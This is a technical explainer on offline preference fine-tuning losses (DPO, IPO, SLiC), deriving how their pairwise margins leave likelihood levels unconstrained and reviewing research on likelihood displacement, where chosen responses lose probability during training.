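# Calibration objectives for offline preference fine-tuning, and why DPO, IPO and SLiC can miscalibrate likelihoods

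## Response likelihoods, preference pairs and implicit rewards

Offline preference fine-tuning adjusts a language model using stored comparisons between responses. Each record holds a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one, and training shifts the model towards the first response and away from the second. The best-known method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) and SLiC (Sequence Likelihood Calibration) are closely related. All three reward a gap between the two responses, which can widen even while the preferred response becomes less likely. This can happen because a term common to both responses cancels when the gap is calculated.

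### The log-probability of a response

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) × …

The letter π stands for "policy", a word from reinforcement learning that here means the model as a probability distribution over responses.

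Suppose the prompt is "Does garlic help with colds?", the response is "It may help", and each word is one token. If the model gives "It" a probability of 0.5, then "may" 0.2, then "help" 0.4, the response has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.04. The natural logarithm of this probability is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities, −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.92 = −3.22. A real response also ends with a stop token, which adds one more term. The prompt's tokens affect these probabilities but add no terms to the sum.

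Lambert's *Course Prereqs*, a refresher for his course on training language models, explains that logarithms are used because products of many small numbers underflow on a computer and because sums are easier to differentiate. Even a 200-token response with a typical token probability of 0.8 has a probability of roughly 4 in 10²⁰, or a log-probability of about −45. Log-probabilities also fall with length, so comparing those of a short answer and a long one reveals little about quality. Comparing the same answer's log-probability under two versions of a model is much more informative, and the methods below do this.

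### Supervised fine-tuning and the reference model

A model that has only been pretrained continues text, which is often a poor way to answer a question. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe an early GPT model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and replied with another instruction, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual first remedy. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to make those responses more likely. The loss is the negative log-probability of the response, summed over its tokens and averaged over the data. SFT has a target for every token, but its data contain no bad answers, so other responses lose probability only because the probabilities of all responses must sum to one.

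Preference training normally starts from the SFT model and keeps a frozen copy of it as the reference model, π_ref. The copy being trained is π_θ, where θ stands for its adjustable parameters. The two start out identical. Where no suitable SFT model existed, as with one set of dialogues from Anthropic, Rafailov and colleagues made one by fine-tuning an off-the-shelf model on only the preferred responses. They did this to reduce the mismatch between the reference model and the unknown model that had written the data.

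The quantity to watch from here on is the log ratio of a response:

ρ(x, y) = log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)

The log ratio is zero at the start of training, positive if training has made the response more likely, and negative if training has made it less likely. In the garlic example, if training raises the probability of "may" from 0.2 to 0.3 and leaves the other two token probabilities unchanged, the response's probability rises from 0.04 to 0.06 and its log ratio is log 1.5, or about 0.41.

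### Preference pairs, and what "offline" means

A preference pair consists of a chosen response, y_w (for "win"), and a rejected response, y_l (for "lose"), to the same prompt x. Jurafsky and Martin adapt a pair from Anthropic's data that answers a question about whether garlic helps with colds. The chosen answer is "It can be helpful against colds, but may make you stink." The rejected one praises garlic more effusively as an antibiotic and doesn't mention the smell. Neither answer is exemplary, and the label records only that someone preferred one to the other. Both responses in a pair could be good, or both bad.

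Annotators can compare two responses directly, or rank several responses, which can then be split into pairs. In one experiment, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 film review openings, scored them with a sentiment classifier, and took all six pairs from each set of four. This produced 150,000 pairs without a human judge. Language models are now often used as judges too.

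*Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) describes offline methods as those that use only the responses already in the dataset and draw no new samples from the policy during training. Online methods have the model write new responses as it changes, and score those. An offline run is cheaper and simpler, but it doesn't check what the model would now write. The stored responses may not come from the model being trained. For their summarisation experiment, Rafailov and colleagues used comparisons of outputs from a different, though similarly trained, SFT model.

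### From preferences to rewards: the Bradley-Terry model

To learn from comparisons, a method needs some assumption about where they come from. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden score, its reward r(x, y), and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the two scores:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

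Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as rewards of 101 and 100.

The Bradley-Terry assumption is strong. If A beats B three times in four and B beats C three times in four, the model implies that A beats C nine times in ten, but people's preferences may not follow this pattern. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, point out that Bradley-Terry was developed for matching players in games, and that it is unclear why it should suit language-model responses. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, calls it "a useful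 approximation, not a law of nature," which seems to be how the field treats it.

In the older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use this model to train a separate network, the reward model, by adjusting its scores to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. These probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so the data do not determine the scores' overall level. Developers have often shifted the scores to average zero. The shift is harmless in RLHF because adding a constant to every reward for a prompt does not change which response is best.

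### Reward minus β times KL divergence

With a reward in hand, the next step is to train the policy to produce responses that score well. Pushing for reward alone is risky, since a reward model is accurate only on text like the text it came from, and a policy could collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. RLHF therefore charges the policy for moving away from the reference model. For each prompt it maximises

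E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average E runs over responses y that the policy π itself produces. The second term contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The KL divergence from the policy to the reference model is the average log ratio of their probabilities over responses drawn from the policy. It is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match. Swapping the distributions can change its value, because the average would then be taken over the reference model's responses. The coefficient β sets the strength of the KL penalty, so a large β keeps the policy near the reference model, while a small one lets it move further away to increase reward.

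This objective has an exact solution. Written out, it is the policy's average of r − β log(π/π_ref). Dividing by −β turns the problem into minimising the average of

log [π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β))]

If the denominator were a probability distribution, this average would be a KL divergence, and the best policy would simply equal the denominator. It isn't one, because its values over all responses do not add up to one. Dividing by their total repairs that:

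π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

The objective is now KL(π ‖ π*) minus log Z(x). Since log Z(x) does not depend on the policy, the minimum is at π = π*. Lambert's *Lecture 6* gives the same derivation line by line. The result assumes that the policy can be any distribution, which is only approximately true of a real network.

The optimum is the reference model reweighted by reward, and the normaliser Z(x), also known as the partition function, keeps the total at one. Suppose a prompt had only three possible responses, and set β = 1:

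| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reweighted, before dividing by Z | Optimal probability | Log ratio at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1 | 1.359 | 0.784 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.30 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.173 | −0.55 |
| C | 0.20 | −1 | 0.074 | 0.042 | −1.55 |

Z is the sum of the fourth column, 1.733. With β at 0.5, the reward has more weight and A's probability rises to 0.92. Response B has a reward of zero and is better than C, but it loses probability because A gains so much. In a preference pair of B and C, the chosen response, B, would therefore become less likely even under the optimal policy.

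Z(x) is easy to compute for three responses, but for a real model it sums over every possible response. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of just 100 tokens, so nobody can compute the sum, and even estimating it takes a lot of computation. Researchers knew the formula for π* long before DPO, but this sum made it hard to use directly, so RLHF relied on reinforcement learning instead.

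### Inverting the optimum

Rafailov and colleagues got round Z(x) by reading the formula backwards. Taking logarithms of both sides and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the optimal policy:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

So any policy can represent a reward function, the one for which it would be optimal. The first term on the right, β times the log ratio, is the implicit reward, which differs from the reward by β log Z(x). In the table, log Z is 0.55, and each log ratio is 0.55 below the corresponding reward.

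Now take two responses to the same prompt, and write ρ_w and ρ_l for the log ratios of the chosen and the rejected one. Z(x) depends on the prompt, the reference model, β and the reward function, but it is the same number for both responses. In the difference it drops out:

r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β(ρ_w + log Z(x)) − β(ρ_l + log Z(x)) = β(ρ_w − ρ_l)

The difference ρ_w − ρ_l is the margin. The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between rewards, so the probability that y_w beats y_l becomes σ(β(ρ_w − ρ_l)). This is easy to compute because each response requires only one log-probability from the policy and one from the frozen reference model. The DPO loss trains the policy to make the recorded choices probable, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits this with making training much simpler and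 more stable than RLHF. Z(x) also cancels in any other loss that uses the two rewards only through their difference, with or without a sigmoid.

But the same step removes all trace of the absolute level. Add 5 to both ρ_w and ρ_l, or subtract 5 from both, and the margin stays where it was. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, start from this point: pairwise losses ignore the actual values of the implicit rewards, so the chosen response can keep losing likelihood as long as the margin stays large. (They define the implicit reward without the factor β.)

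Rafailov and colleagues noticed that preferences don't determine the level of the implicit reward, but argued that this is harmless. Two reward functions that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt predict the same preferences and lead to the same optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues also argued that the level is fixed by the requirement that a policy's probabilities sum to one, since only one reward function in each such family meets it. The argument is correct, but it concerns a reward function over all possible responses. A dataset contains only a few responses per prompt, usually two, and the sum-to-one requirement only weakly constrains the probabilities of any two responses.

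In the three-response example, suppose the data compare only A with B. The optimal policy, with A at 0.784 and B at 0.173, has a margin of 1 and a predicted 73% win rate for A over B. A policy that gives A 0.400, B 0.088 and C 0.512 has the same margin and predicted win rate. Under the second policy, however, the chosen response, A, is below its reference probability of 0.50, and C, the worst of the three, is the most likely answer.

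## What the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses control and what they leave free

A preference loss penalises each pair according to its margin, m = ρ_w − ρ_l, and training lowers the average penalty. The margin is zero at the start of training and becomes positive as the model moves towards the recorded choice. DPO, IPO and SLiC penalise m differently, so they aim for margins of different widths. None of their pairwise penalties determines how likely the two responses end up being. Only the original SLiC loss has a further term that fixes a likelihood, and later work often drops that term.

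### DPO's logistic loss

For one pair, the DPO loss is

L_DPO = −log σ(βm) = log(1 + exp(−βm))

This is the negative log of the probability that the policy's implicit rewards give to the recorded choice. Rafailov and colleagues wanted the policy that RLHF aims for without the reinforcement learning, and this loss lets them train it by fitting a two-way classifier. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 at a margin of zero to 0.31 at a margin of 10 and 0.007 at a margin of 50, but it never reaches zero.

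A gradient descent step moves the parameters in the direction

βσ(−βm) × [∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x)]

where ∇ log π_θ(y|x) is the direction in which the log-probability of y rises fastest. The factor in front is the gradient weight. It is close to β when the model has the pair badly wrong, β/2 at the start of training, and nearly zero once the margin is large. Rafailov and colleagues found that the weight matters in practice, because a version without it could make the model degenerate.

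"Direct Preference Optimization" describes the bracketed term in the DPO gradient as raising the likelihood of the chosen response and lowering that of the rejected one. Each part of the term has that effect on its own, but the update follows the difference between the two log-likelihood gradients. If those gradients point in largely the same direction, the update can lower both likelihoods.

Whether the DPO loss is minimized at a finite margin depends on the labels. If the same pair appears many times and annotators pick y_w 80% of the time, the average loss is smallest where σ(βm) = 0.8, which gives a margin m of about 14 for β = 0.1. A pair that appears only once has a recorded preference of 100%, so widening its margin always lowers the loss.

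### IPO's squared loss

IPO was a response to this incentive to increase the margin without limit. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, consider a response that always beats another. The Bradley-Terry model can represent this only with an infinite difference in reward, and the optimal policy then gives the losing response a probability of zero, however large the KL penalty's coefficient β is. The problem is common in small samples, where a true preference of 80% can easily show up as 100% in a handful of labels. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF suffers less because its reward model underfits the data and so never reaches infinite rewards. DPO loses this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

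"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" traces DPO's overfitting to the quantity it maximises. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO both maximise the average of log(q/(1 − q)) minus a KL penalty, where q is the probability that a response beats one drawn from the source of the data. These log-odds grow without limit as q approaches 1. IPO keeps the penalty but maximises the average of q itself (the "identity" in its name), which can't exceed 1. Its optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(q̄(y)/β) and normalises, where q̄(y) is the response's average chance of winning. The margin between two responses, which is the difference in their log-probability ratios to the reference, therefore can't exceed 1/β.

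To turn this into a loss on stored pairs, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues use each record twice. The record that y_w beat y_l contributes (m − 1/β)², and the same record with the roles reversed contributes m². The average of these is (m − 1/(2β))² plus a constant, so the loss is

L_IPO = (m − 1/(2β))²

IPO's gradient weight is 1/β − 2m, where m is the margin. The weight is zero at the target margin of 1/(2β), positive below it and negative above it, so IPO narrows a margin that has grown too wide. With β = 0.1, the target is 5. At that margin, the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's is e⁵ (about 148) times the ratio under the reference model.

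In a toy problem with a uniform reference model and two responses, one of which always wins, DPO's optimum gives the winner a probability of 100% for any β. IPO's gives it 62% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also trained small policies over three responses, with one comparison for each of the three pairs and a consistent ranking. After 18,000 steps, DPO had put all the probability on the top response at every β they tried, while IPO stayed closer to the uniform reference as β rose. The comparisons in these problems include every possible response, but a language model's comparisons leave out nearly all of them.

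IPO's target is also relative to the reference model. As *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out, the loss trains the policy to favour the chosen response by a constant amount more than the reference model did. The loss can therefore be zero while the policy still ranks the rejected response higher. For example, if the reference model gave the rejected response a log-probability 8 higher than the chosen one, reaching a target of 5 still leaves it 3 higher, or about 20 times as likely.

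### SLiC-HF's hinge loss and its target text

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, had a practical complaint about RLHF. The usual reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, needs extra networks in memory and slow sampling during training. An earlier method, SLiC, ranked a model's outputs by their similarity to a reference text and trained the model to give the better ones more probability, which is what "calibration" means in its name. SLiC-HF ranks them by human preference instead. Its loss is

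L_SLiC-HF = max(0, δ − log π_θ(y_w|x) + log π_θ(y_l|x)) − λ log π_θ(y_ref|x)

The first term is a hinge on plain log-probabilities, with no reference model. It falls linearly until the chosen response's log-probability exceeds the rejected one's by δ, which Zhao and colleagues set to 1, and then stays at zero. Its gradient weight is therefore 1 before the threshold and 0 after it, so a pair that the SFT model already ranks correctly by more than δ adds nothing to this term at the start of training.

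The second term is the supervised cross-entropy loss on a target text y_ref, weighted by λ. This target can be the human-written answer from the supervised data or the best-ranked of several outputs sampled from the SFT model. Its subscript does not refer to the reference model π_ref. Zhao and colleagues included the term to keep the model near the SFT model, as a KL penalty would, but without a second copy of the weights.

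On a Reddit summarisation task, the choice of target made little difference. When SLiC-HF trained on sampled outputs labelled by a separate ranking model, its summaries beat the human-written ones 86.2% of the time with human-written targets and 85.5% with the best outputs as targets, according to that same ranking model. The SFT model's summaries won 45.0% of the time. Training directly on stored human comparisons of other models' summaries was less stable. The hinge loss fell as expected, but the summaries kept getting longer. Zhao and colleagues suspected that the other models' summaries were too unlike their own model's. They still reached a win rate of 82.9% by using the ranking model to choose which checkpoint to keep.

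### One family of losses

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, put the three pairwise penalties into one formula. Each is f(βm) for some function f:

- DPO uses the logistic loss, f(z) = log(1 + exp(−z)).
- IPO uses the squared loss, f(z) = (z − 1)².
- SLiC uses the hinge loss, f(z) = max(0, 1 − z).

DPO, IPO and SLiC all use old losses from binary classification. A classifier should minimise the share of pairs it puts in the wrong order, but that share changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't minimise it directly. Statisticians therefore use a continuous function in its place. Other functions they have used this way, such as the exponential loss in AdaBoost, give previously unnamed preference losses.

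Published versions of the IPO loss use β differently. Tang and colleagues' squared loss has its target at m = 1/β, twice the original target. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) writes IPO as (βm − 1/2)², which keeps the original target but multiplies the loss by β².

For every member of the family, a training step follows

−βf′(βm) × [∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x)]

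where f′ is the slope of f. The choice of f changes only the number in front. The table gives this weight at β = 0.1, using the original IPO loss and, for SLiC, the hinge on log ratios.

| Margin m | DPO | IPO | Hinge on log ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 15 | 0.018 | −20 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.0007 | −90 | 0 |

Only the signs can be compared between columns, because a change of learning rate could rescale the sizes in any of them. At a margin of 50, DPO is still weakly widening the margin, the hinge loss has already stopped widening it, at 10, and IPO is narrowing it.

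Tang and colleagues conclude that DPO needs a larger β than the squared loss to keep a policy equally close to the reference policy. Their summarisation experiments support this. When an 11-billion-parameter preference model judged the outputs, the squared loss did best at a β of about 1 and most of the other losses at about 10, but the best scores were similar across losses. These results suggest that choosing β well matters more than choosing the loss function f.

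Their account of how these losses keep the policy near the reference model is less secure. For small margins, a smooth f is approximately

f(βm) ≈ f(0) + f′(0)βm + ½f″(0)β²m²

The slope f′(0) is negative, so the middle term rewards a wider margin, and the last term penalises the margin's square. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) compares this penalty to a KL penalty. Tang and colleagues distinguish the two more carefully, but they say that when the squared term is at its minimum, the policy matches the reference model on every response in the data. That doesn't follow unless the data cover every possible response. A margin of zero on every pair means only that the two responses in each pair have equal log ratios. A policy that halves the probability of every response in the data, and moves the other half to responses outside the data, also has a margin of zero on every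 pair.

Tang and colleagues' measurements suggest that the squared margin is a loose substitute for the KL divergence. The two moved together while the policy stayed near the reference model, but less closely when β was small and the margins grew quickly.

### Adding a constant to both log-probabilities

Adding the same constant to both log ratios leaves the margin m unchanged, so these losses don't change either. Suppose a second policy π′ satisfies log π′(y|x) = log π_θ(y|x) + c for both responses in the pair. The reference model stays the same, so both log ratios change by c, which cancels from m. Every loss of the form f(βm), including DPO, IPO and the hinge on log ratios, therefore has the same value for both policies. The constant also cancels in the SLiC-HF hinge, which uses the difference between plain log-probabilities, but not in SLiC-HF's cross-entropy term, which contains only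 one log-probability.

This matters only if a policy like π′ exists. Adding c to both log-probabilities multiplies both probabilities by e^c, and their sum can't exceed one, so c can be at most −log(π_θ(y_w|x) + π_θ(y_l|x)). But c has no lower bound, so both responses can become less likely without limit, as long as other responses take up the probability.

It also helps to separate the margin from the level. Let s be the average of the two log ratios. Then

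ρ_w = s + m/2 and ρ_l = s − m/2

A pairwise loss depends on m and not on s. The chosen response is more likely than it was under the reference model only if s is greater than −m/2. For IPO at its target with β = 0.1, ρ_w is s + 2.5 and ρ_l is s − 2.5. The finite target fixes the difference between them at 5 but leaves s free. At s = 0, the chosen response is more likely than under the reference model, while at s = −20 both responses are far less likely.

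### Three responses, two policies, one loss

Suppose a prompt has a chosen response, a rejected response and one other, which stands for everything else the model might write. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Compare two policies that training might produce:

| | Chosen | Rejected | Other | ρ_w | ρ_l | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
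| Policy A | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.51 | −1.79 | 2.30 |
| Policy B | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.945 | −1.79 | −4.09 | 2.30 |

Both policies make the chosen response ten times as likely as the rejected one, so both have a margin of log 10, or 2.30. Policy B is policy A with c = −log 10. At β = 0.1, both policies have a DPO loss of 0.58, an IPO loss of 7.28 and a hinge loss on log ratios of 0.77. Both have a SLiC-HF hinge loss of zero at δ = 1.

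Yet Policy A gives the preferred answer half the time, while Policy B gives it 5% of the time. The other responses from Policy B are mostly ones that no annotator compared with any other, and these make up 94.5% of its output.

IPO has the same problem, even though its target is finite. When β is 1/(2 log 10) ≈ 0.217, the target 1/(2β) is log 10, so both policies have an IPO loss of zero. Their KL divergences from the reference model are 0.22 for policy A and 0.70 for policy B. The KL penalty in the objective from which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues derived IPO is therefore more than three times as large for policy B, but the IPO loss on this pair does not reflect that difference.

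Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that IPO's loss has a single best policy if the source of the data can produce every response that the reference model can. Their appendix gives an example where this condition fails, with three responses of which the data source produces only two. Any policy with the right ratio between the probabilities of those two is a global minimum, so there are infinitely many. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) derives an explicit formula for IPO's solution, likewise assuming that both the data source and the reference model give every response some probability. Preference datasets for language models fall far short of that coverage.

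*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) states that IPO, like DPO, keeps the ratio of the two responses' likelihoods near the reference ratio but does not keep each likelihood near its own reference value. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' claim that IPO always regularises the policy towards the reference model is therefore true only of the ratio.

The losses have the same value at A and B, so whether training moves a policy towards one or the other depends on how the model learns. If the policy were a table with one adjustable score per response, converted to probabilities by a softmax, gradient descent would raise the chosen response's score, lower the rejected one's by the same amount and leave the third unchanged. Starting from the reference model, it would reach a margin of log 10 at about (0.66, 0.07, 0.28), with the chosen response more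 than twice as likely as before. A language model has no separate score for each response, so an update that changes the likelihood of one response also changes the likelihoods of others. In real training runs, the chosen response often becomes less likely.

### Two losses called SLiC

The name SLiC now covers at least two losses, and the criticism that pairwise losses ignore the level applies to them differently. The second version comes from Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, a team that included most of the researchers behind SLiC-HF. They wanted to put SLiC and DPO on a common statistical footing. DPO, they observed, is logistic regression on preference data, and SLiC is almost a support vector machine, a classifier that uses the hinge loss. To complete the parallel they replaced the plain log-probabilities with log ratios:

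L_hinge-norm = max(0, 1 − γm)

Here γ has the same role as β, and the hinge loss reaches zero at a margin of 1/γ. Their usual setting of γ = 0.05 gives a threshold of 20, compared with 1 in the original, where the threshold applies to plain log-probabilities.

Liu and colleagues also dropped the cross-entropy term because it hadn't significantly improved their final results. Those results measured output quality, so they don't show how the term affects likelihoods.

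Later papers often call the new loss SLiC. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) does so while crediting the change to Liu and colleagues. Tang and colleagues attribute the log-ratio hinge to the original paper and note that they leave out its supervised component. Xiao and colleagues cite both papers for the SLiC loss they compare with Cal-DPO, and their formula is the log-ratio hinge with no cross-entropy term. Agarwal and colleagues instead list SLiC-HF with a cross-entropy regulariser and no reference model in its pairwise part. *SimPO* (2024) gives another form, with plain log-probabilities and the cross-entropy term on the chosen response.

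Xiao and colleagues object that the loss ignores the actual values of the implicit rewards. This is true of DPO, IPO and the log-ratio hinge. In the original SLiC-HF, it is true of the hinge term but not of the whole loss, because the term −λ log π_θ(y_ref|x) rises whenever the target text becomes less likely.

How much this helps the chosen response depends on the target. In the three-response example, if the target is the chosen response, the extra term is 0.69λ for policy A and 3.00λ for policy B, so the loss is now lower for A. If the target is the third response, the term is 0.80λ for A and 0.06λ for B, so the loss is lower for B. A human-written target is often neither of the two responses in the pair. Training on it may still help the chosen response indirectly, since good answers to the same prompt tend to have a lot in common and the model learns them with the same parameters, but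 the formula doesn't guarantee this.

The best sampled output is a more direct anchor. Zhao and colleagues rank eight samples in a knockout tournament, and the winner is the chosen response in three of the seven resulting pairs. The version of SLiC in *SimPO* anchors the chosen response in every pair. The version in Xiao and colleagues' comparison has no anchor of either kind, so its results can't show how the original loss would have compared with Cal-DPO.

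## When the chosen response becomes less likely, and when that does harm

A pairwise loss doesn't fix the overall level of the two likelihoods, which tends to fall in practice. After DPO training, a model often gives the chosen responses in its training data less probability than it did before. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) called this likelihood displacement, and showed that it can turn a model that refuses most unsafe requests into one that complies with most of them. But it isn't always right to make the chosen response more likely, and some models do best after its likelihood has fallen a little.

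### What the definition covers

Razin and colleagues compare the model before and after training. Displacement has occurred if the preference loss is lower after training and the average log-probability of the chosen responses in the dataset is lower too:

average of log π_after(y_w|x) < average of log π_before(y_w|x)

If training starts from the reference model, this means the average ρ_w is negative. A single pair shows displacement if its chosen response has lost log-probability.

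The definition implies that the rejected response has also become less likely on average. The DPO, IPO and log-ratio hinge losses are convex functions of the margin that slope downwards at zero, so the average loss can fall below its starting value only if the average margin is positive. Since the average ρ_w is negative, the average ρ_l must be even lower.

When the chosen response loses probability, other responses gain it. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign if the responses that gain are as good as the chosen one, for instance because they mean the same thing. They call it catastrophic if the probability goes to substantially worse responses, such as ones with the opposite meaning. The distinction doesn't depend on how much probability the chosen response loses. Users wouldn't notice if nearly all of it went to a paraphrase, for example.

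Displacement is easy to confuse with two other faults. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.20 and the rejected one 0.30. Each row below is a policy that training might produce from there:

| Outcome | Chosen | Rejected | ρ_w | ρ_l | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended result | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.69 | −1.10 | 1.79 |
| Displacement | 0.10 | 0.02 | −0.69 | −2.71 | 2.01 |
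| Ranking failure | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.22 | −0.11 | 0.33 |
| Both rise | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.29 | 0.52 |

All four policies have a lower DPO loss than the reference model, and the displaced one has the lowest.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* documents ranking failures, in which the rejected response is still more likely than the chosen one after training. A ranking failure can occur even when the chosen response gains probability. When displacement occurs, the model often ranks the pair correctly, as it did in Razin and colleagues' experiments. A developer who checks only how often the model ranks pairs correctly would miss the displacement.

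The fault in the last row is the opposite of displacement. The chosen response becomes more likely, but so does the rejected one. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, saw this when they fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model only on correct solutions to school mathematics problems. The incorrect solutions also became more likely, and their likelihood ended up close to that of the correct ones, presumably because the two kinds of solution share most of their wording.

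### Early reports

Pal and colleagues reported in February 2024 that chosen responses can become less likely, and proposed a modified DPO loss in the same paper. Four more groups, led by Yuan, Tajwar, Rafailov and Pang, reported the same effect that April. Razin and colleagues recount the differing explanations. Pal's group pointed to pairs that differ by only a few words. Tajwar's group blamed similar responses, many training examples, and models with too little capacity to treat them separately. Rafailov, Hejna and two others suspected the supervised fine-tuning that usually comes before DPO.

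Razin and colleagues gave the effect its present name in October 2024. In February 2026, *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* cited eleven papers on it, including *Cal-DPO*. It describes DPO as tending to reduce the probabilities of both responses to zero, which is a much stronger claim than Razin and colleagues' definition, under which a fall in the chosen response's probability from 0.99 to 0.95 also counts.

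### One prompt and one token

Razin and colleagues tested how little it takes to produce displacement by training on a single prompt with one-token answers. They drew prompts from a dataset that asks the model whether it would say a given statement, using statements about whether the end justifies the means. After a round of supervised fine-tuning, they ran 100 steps of DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, with a pair such as "Yes" preferred to "No". They repeated this for ten prompts per pair and discarded every run in which the loss rose at any step, so that unstable training could not explain the results.

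The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over runs.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | DPO | IPO | Notable gainers under DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | 0.89 → 0.74 | variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | 0.88 → 0.01 | variants of "no", and "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | 0.07 → 0.06 | variants of "yes" |
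| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | 0.62 → 0.59 | variants of "no", and "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | 0.99 → 0.95 | variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | 0.91 → 0.66 | variants of "sure", and "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The most dramatic drop was in Llama-3-8B's probability of answering "Yes", which fell from near certainty to 3%. It was also the least harmful, because the probability moved to lowercase "yes" and to versions with a space in front, so the model's answer to the statement was still yes.

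Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" raised the probability of "Yes" by an average of 0.40 by the fifth step. In all eight stable runs, "Yes" was among the three tokens whose probability rose most. Training therefore moved the model towards accepting the statement at first, even though both tokens in the pair reject it. By step 25, "Yes" had dropped out of the top three, and the biggest gainer was "no" with a leading space, up by 0.90. The same pair had a weaker effect in Gemma-2B, where "Yeah" was among the top gainers in only one run of ten at step 5. When Razin and colleagues skipped the supervised fine-tuning, however, "Yes" was a top gainer in seven of Gemma's ten runs, with an average rise of 0.40.

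The table gives falls from a high point in training to a later low one, whereas the definition of displacement compares the start with the end. In four of the six DPO settings, the chosen token finished well above its starting probability in every stable run. OLMo's "Yes" was up by 0.18 after 100 steps, Gemma's "Yes" by 0.71 and its "No" by 0.84, and Llama's "Sure" by 0.86. The falls in these runs were temporary, so they don't meet the definition. OLMo's "No" and Llama's "Yes" are stronger cases, since by the end each was missing from the top gainers in all or nearly all runs.

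A rise followed by a fall also appears at larger scale. *ACPO* (2026) tracked the chosen response's implicit reward under DPO in models that take images as well as text, and found that it rose briefly and then declined steadily. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) found that a single gradient step on one pair made the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. When they took the step on a whole batch of pairs, many chosen responses became less likely at once. So whether displacement appears in an experiment depends partly on how long the model is trained and on how many pairs.

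Razin and colleagues' runs show that several early explanations of displacement don't identify necessary conditions. Displacement occurred with a single prompt, so it doesn't require a large dataset. It also occurred in an 8-billion-parameter model, which has ample capacity to learn one answer, so it doesn't require limited capacity. Long responses and supervised fine-tuning aren't necessary either. Without supervised fine-tuning, Llama's probability of "Yes" still fell from 0.94 to 0.10. Any of these factors could still make displacement worse.

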